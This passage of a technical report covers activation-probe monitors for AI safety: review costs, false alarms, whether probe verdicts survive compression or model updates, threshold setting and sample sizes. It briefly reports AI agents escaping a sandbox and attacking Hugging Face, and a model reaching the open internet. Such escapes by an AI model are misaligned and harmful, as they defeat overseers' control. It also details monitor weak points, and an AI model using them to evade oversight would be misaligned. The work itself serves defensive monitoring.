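If people check everything the probe flags, a cascade with many false alarms in its first stage only moves the cost from computers to reviewers. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, the probe would flag 55,000 out of every million exchanges. If a review takes two minutes and costs $1, checking those by hand would cost $55,000, while a text monitor would cost $88 to read all million.

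An automated second stage changes the result. Anthropic's complete system flagged 500 exchanges per million, which would cost $500 to review. With human review as a third stage, the formula becomes

C = C₁ + f × C₂ + g × C₃

where g is the share of exchanges that reach a person and C₃ is the cost of each review. In this example, the first two stages cost about $5 and the reviewers cost 100 times as much. A developer who wants to save money should therefore concentrate on reducing g, even if that means a larger second model.

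Reducing g is difficult when legitimate work resembles an attack. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes the data company's detector for dangerous activity by AI agents. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from inside the company, confirmed 21 as dangerous, and found that 561 (92%) were authorised engineering and security work. If each review took half an hour, every confirmed case would take about 15 hours of work. The detector reads records of the agents' actions, not activations, so these figures don't measure how well probes work. They suggest that a second stage needs context as well as a better model, since Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether the work was authorised.

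OpenAI's system adds another automated stage to supply that context. If the reviewer model flags something, an investigative agent reads the available transcripts, reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this agent can decide whether a case needs human review. An investigation may require far more computation than a single reading of the text, but only a few cases are investigated.

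When OpenAI replayed the records of July's Hugging Face attack through the system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the open internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed. But reviewers can realistically respond within three minutes only if they aren't busy with thousands of false alarms.

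## Testing whether verdicts survive compression

A developer can use the margin to estimate how many verdicts compression will change, but the estimate's assumptions about compression errors may be wrong. The developer can test this directly by scoring the original and restored activations with the same probe and threshold, then counting the exchanges where the verdicts differ.

Most of the published evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than a stored copy:

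| What changes | What the probe reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the activations | An approximation of what the model computed | Rounding to 4 bits before storage |
| The numerical settings | Activations from another run of the same model | A different batch size |
| The model | Activations from an altered model | Rounded weights or further training |

The only direct way for a service to test whether verdicts survive compression is to compress copies of activations it has already captured and compare the monitor's verdicts on the copies and the originals. A second run can produce different text, and an altered model can represent the same property along a different direction, so in either case a verdict could change for reasons other than compression.

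### Compressed copies

No published study appears to have applied a fixed safety probe to activations before and after compression and counted how many verdicts changed. The closest is *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), which is mainly about storing activations to train sparse autoencoders. It also trains linear probes on compressed activations and compares them with probes trained on 32-bit activations. The probes classify film reviews as positive or negative and sort news stories by topic.

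Storing rotated activations in 8 bits didn't change the accuracy by even one example on either task. The new probe's weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the old probe's, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The similarity was 0.998 on both tasks at 6 bits with rotation, and 0.991 and 0.995 at 8 bits without rotation. For comparison, refitting a probe on different random splits of the data gave average similarities of 0.80 and 0.77.

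Rotation therefore preserved the probe better at 6 bits than plain rounding did at 8. The rotated 8-bit files loaded at 64% of the speed of the unrotated ones, but even the slowest format supplied activations about five times as fast as the training run needed them.

These results are encouraging, but accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because new errors and corrections cancel out. Retraining also lets a probe adapt to compressed data, which a probe already in use can't do. The two tasks are fairly easy, and the evidence is often spread over the whole text, whereas an attack may occupy one sentence. Using 6 to 8 bits per value also shrinks the data only by a factor of two to three, and the running example needs a factor of 11.

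GateWatch compresses much further, to one bit per feature, but Spanioli and David trained its rules on those bits, so the rules' accuracy doesn't show how well an existing probe would work after the same compression.

### The same model with different arithmetic

Two runs of a model on the same text often give slightly different activations. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many requests it processes together (the batch size), and the order affects the rounding error. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much these differences matter for probes.

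Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests, using a 32-bit number format and two 16-bit ones, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range than float16, but its rounding steps are eight times as large. The 768 probes, which included linear probes and small neural networks, classified film reviews or detected spam. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one number format at a batch size of 4, then tested it on activations from the other settings.

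For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons. Khatri then compared individual verdicts from final-layer probes between pairs of runs. At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed.

The models also generated 20 tokens after each prompt, always choosing the most likely one. Rounding sometimes changed which token was most likely, and the two runs then continued with different text. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed:

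| Difference between runs | Last prompt token | 20th generated token, same text | 20th generated token, different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in 32-bit | 0% | 0% | Never occurred |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.14% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
| 32-bit or bfloat16 | 0.12% | 0.24% | 12.9% |

Most of the verdict changes therefore came from differences in the text. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the text of 25% of examples within the first 20 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size never changed a token or any of the 201,960 verdicts.

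The change in accuracy understated how many verdicts changed. At the 20th token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 points, about a ninth as much. Accuracy moved so little because 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Even at the prompt, the change in accuracy was only half the share of changed verdicts. Khatri therefore recommends reporting agreement on individual examples.

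Compression and replay both use existing text, so the low flip rates for identical text apply. For the two larger models, changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered activations by about 1% of their length. Rounding a rotated activation to 8 bits causes an error of about the same size, so 0.14% is a reasonable first guess for the flip rate of 8-bit storage. At 4 bits, the error is about 15 times as large. If flips increase in proportion, as the flip-rate formula predicts, about 2% of verdicts would change.

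That extrapolation is crude because Khatri's errors were largest in the directions where activations vary most, whereas rounding after rotation spreads errors fairly evenly over all directions, including those where activations vary little. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive to errors, because they work at low false-positive rates on harder examples with smaller margins. A monitor that compares an activation with its nearest neighbours in a stored set may be more sensitive still. In bfloat16, the sets of ten nearest neighbours at the prompt overlapped by about 95% on average when the batch size changed.

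A number format can also fail when activations exceed the largest value it can hold. In float16, this made 80% of the stored data from Gemma-3-4B invalid. A developer should check for invalid values before comparing verdicts.

### Compressing or retraining the model

Rounding a model's weights changes the activations it computes. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with 16-bit and 4-bit weights on the same 1,000 questions and answers. The two versions' last-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. If the activations are also equally long, the difference between them is about 20% of their length. Storing rotated activations in 4 bits produces an error of about 15% of the activation's length.

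Chauhan trained a separate probe on each version of the model to predict whether its answer was correct. On held-out trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.72 with 4-bit weights and 0.74 with 16-bit weights, a difference well within the statistical error. On questions that have no answer, the AUROCs were 0.44 and 0.43, no better than guessing, so we can't tell from them whether rounding did any harm. The choice of layer mattered more, since a probe on layer 8 of the 16-bit version reached 0.63 on the same questions.

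Chauhan's comparison shows that the information survived on trivia questions, but because each version had its own probe, it doesn't show whether an existing probe would have given the same verdicts. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 4-bit weights. The probes detected false answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but those figures also don't show how the same probes would have done at full precision.

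In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them, without retraining, to updated versions of the same models. The 12 updates included several ways of rounding the weights and several uses of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. QLoRA does the same on a model with 4-bit weights. With four kinds of probe, six layers and five training samples, this gave 2,520 results.

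| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights, basic method | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Rounded weights, GPTQ or AWQ method | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

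Rounding rarely damaged a probe, but fine-tuning often did. Methods for rounding weights are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, the share of results with large drops was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar.

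AUROC understated the loss at low false-positive rates. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of high-stakes cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. (That second figure is imprecise, because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.)

Most of the damaged probes could be repaired because fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction without removing the information. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, then fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones so that the old probe could read them. In a test of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair and this method repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. The personal-information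 probe's AUROC had fallen by 0.13–0.15 from 0.855, and the repair brought it back to 0.853–0.861.

A developer could use the same method to correct a systematic distortion in compressed activations. It can't recover information that the compressor discarded.

Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, is another way to compress a model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) removed up to half the weights from four models and measured how well existing sparse autoencoders still worked. Removing the smallest weights did the most damage, because a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Methods that took typical inputs into account did much less damage. The middle layers were the most sensitive under every method. Aiersilan's best probes on Llama and Mistral mostly read these layers, so a developer who prunes a model should retest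 mid-layer probes first.

### Setting the threshold first

A developer should choose the threshold before looking at the test data, because moving it afterwards can hide flips. Gao describes a method that also limits false alarms:

1. Collect harmless cases that played no part in training the probe and won't be part of the final test. If one case gives several chances for a false alarm, keep only its highest score.
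2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and treat each one as a possible threshold.
3. For each threshold, calculate an upper limit on the false-positive rate with 95% confidence. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, the limit is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is within the budget for false alarms. If none qualifies, don't set a threshold.

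With 100 harmless cases, for example, using the fifth-highest score as the threshold gives a limit of 8.9%, which fits a budget of 10%.

The system abstains when no threshold qualifies, which happens when there are too few harmless cases to show that alarms would stay within the budget. If a threshold would flag 5% of harmless traffic, the chance that none of m harmless cases scores above it is 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. A 5% budget therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases, a 10% budget 29, a 1% budget 299 and a 0.1% budget 2,995.

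Gao tried the method on four tasks. These are the results for activation probes with a 10% budget:

| What the probe predicts | Harmless cases for setting the threshold | Upper limit | False positives in the test | Positive cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message is high-stakes | 69 | 8.8% | 2.0% | 65% |
| The model will refuse a request | 372 | 9.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| An agent will follow a malicious instruction | 100 | 8.9% | 18.7% | 53% |
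| A web agent will fail at its task | 23 | None | Abstained | Abstained |

The web-agent probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but 23 cases were too few for either a 5% or a 10% budget. The probe raised no alarms in the test, so it raised no false ones.

On the malicious-instruction task, the false-positive rate was more than twice the limit. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate this high, so the two sets almost certainly differed. The guarantee applies only to new cases like those used to set the threshold. The threshold that Guan and colleagues set failed in a similar way on their test data.

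The malicious-instruction task also shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at a particular threshold. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 on this task, but with a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

A developer also has to decide whether to count each model call or each task as one case. If a harmless task involves ten calls and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will raise at least one. A false-alarm budget set per task therefore needs a threshold based on the highest score in each task. The choice also affects the flip rate, because a changed verdict on one call may not change whether the service stops the whole task.

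To test compression, the developer should set the threshold on the original activations and apply it unchanged to both the original and compressed copies. If compression shifts all the scores, a threshold refitted on the compressed activations may work better, so that result is worth reporting too. Reporting only the refitted result would mix the effect of compression with the effect of moving the threshold.

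### Comparing verdicts one by one

Once the probe, pooling rule and threshold are fixed, the comparison works as follows:

1. Run the model once on each test exchange and capture the activations.
2. Compress and restore a copy.
3. Score the original and the restored copy with the same code.
4. Record both scores, both verdicts and the correct label if there is one.
5. Run the model again on the same text and score those activations without compression. Any flips here come from the arithmetic and give a background rate for comparison.

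Suppose a test includes 500 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Flagged both times | Flag lost | Flag added | Not flagged either time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 285 | 15 | 12 | 188 |
| Harmless | 75 | 25 | 22 | 9,878 |

After compression, the monitor misses 15 of the 300 harmful exchanges it originally caught, or 5%. This loss is hard to see in the overall figures, because the monitor makes 300 mistakes both before and after compression, which leaves its accuracy at 97.1%, and only 0.7% of its verdicts flip. The compressed monitor also catches 12 harmful exchanges that the original missed, but these don't make up for the lost ones if those include the most serious attack. The report should therefore give each kind of flip separately, starting with lost true positives.

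It should also group the flips by their original margin, measured in multiples of the typical score error. Most flips should occur at margins below about two typical errors. If many occur well above that, the errors may be larger for some kinds of text, or the code may have a bug. There should be few such cases, so a developer can examine them by hand.

A low flip rate is weak evidence that verdicts survive compression if the test contains few flags. A monitor that never raises a flag on either copy has a flip rate of zero, as Gao's web-agent probe would have had. The test set needs enough cases on both sides of the threshold, and enough close to it, to reveal whether compression changes verdicts. If the developer adds borderline cases, the overall flip rate no longer describes ordinary traffic, so the added cases and the ordinary traffic need separate rates.

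The test data should differ from the data used to develop the monitor, including its compressor, because principal components fitted on chat conversations may work badly on computer code or another language. A random split of one dataset isn't enough, because near-copies of the same text can end up in both the training and test sets. In one dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, though removing them hardly affected the results in that case.

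The developer should deliberately include rare cases in the test, because a compressor that discards low-variance directions is most likely to fail on them. The cases should cover each kind of harm the monitor has to catch, as well as unusual languages, very long texts and exchanges where the evidence is in a single token.

If the compressed activations are meant for probes that don't exist yet, testing one probe isn't enough. A developer can simulate future probes by training several on properties that weren't used to design the compressor, then measuring the flip rate for each. Duan's results suggest including narrow properties, such as whether a text contains personal information, as well as broad ones, such as harmfulness. The highest flip rate among these probes is a better guide to an unknown probe than the average, although a future probe could still do worse.

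Agreement on ordinary data doesn't show that a monitor can resist deliberate evasion, because an attacker can search for inputs where it fails.

### How many cases are enough

Finding no flips doesn't prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

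p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no flips | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With no flipped verdicts in 3,000 cases, the flip rate is probably below 0.1%. This upper limit rises to 0.16% with one flip and 0.26% with three.

The limit applies to the mixture of cases in the sample, so it doesn't bound the flip rate for a rare class within it. Suppose ten of the 3,000 cases are requests for help with a biological weapon. Even if compression changed 10% of verdicts on such requests, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no flips in those ten. On their own, ten cases without a flip show only that the flip rate for this class is probably below 26%.

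The cases also have to be independent. Khatri found no flips in 201,960 comparisons, but these came from only 1,870 different texts, scored repeatedly with different models, probes, batch sizes and token positions. If the aim is to predict what happens on new texts, the number of texts matters most, and 1,870 texts without a flip limit the rate to about 0.16%. Treating every comparison as independent would give a limit of 0.0015%, which is too low. For the same reason, 2,000 tokens from one conversation count as one case.

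Large samples of ordinary traffic cost little, because counting flips doesn't require labels. At the replay price given earlier, running the example model costs about $2 for 3,000 exchanges and about $230 for 300,000. The developer can score each exchange and discard its activations immediately, so the test needs almost no storage.

Labels are needed to tell lost detections from removed false alarms, and rare harm is hard to find. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in a particular way, collecting 3,000 real examples would take about 30 million exchanges. Synthetic examples are easier to get but may have unrealistically large margins, as they did in *Sirius-Tiamat*. A developer with 60 real examples and no flips can claim a limit of about 5% on the flip rate for that kind of harm, and should report it separately from the much lower limit for ordinary traffic.
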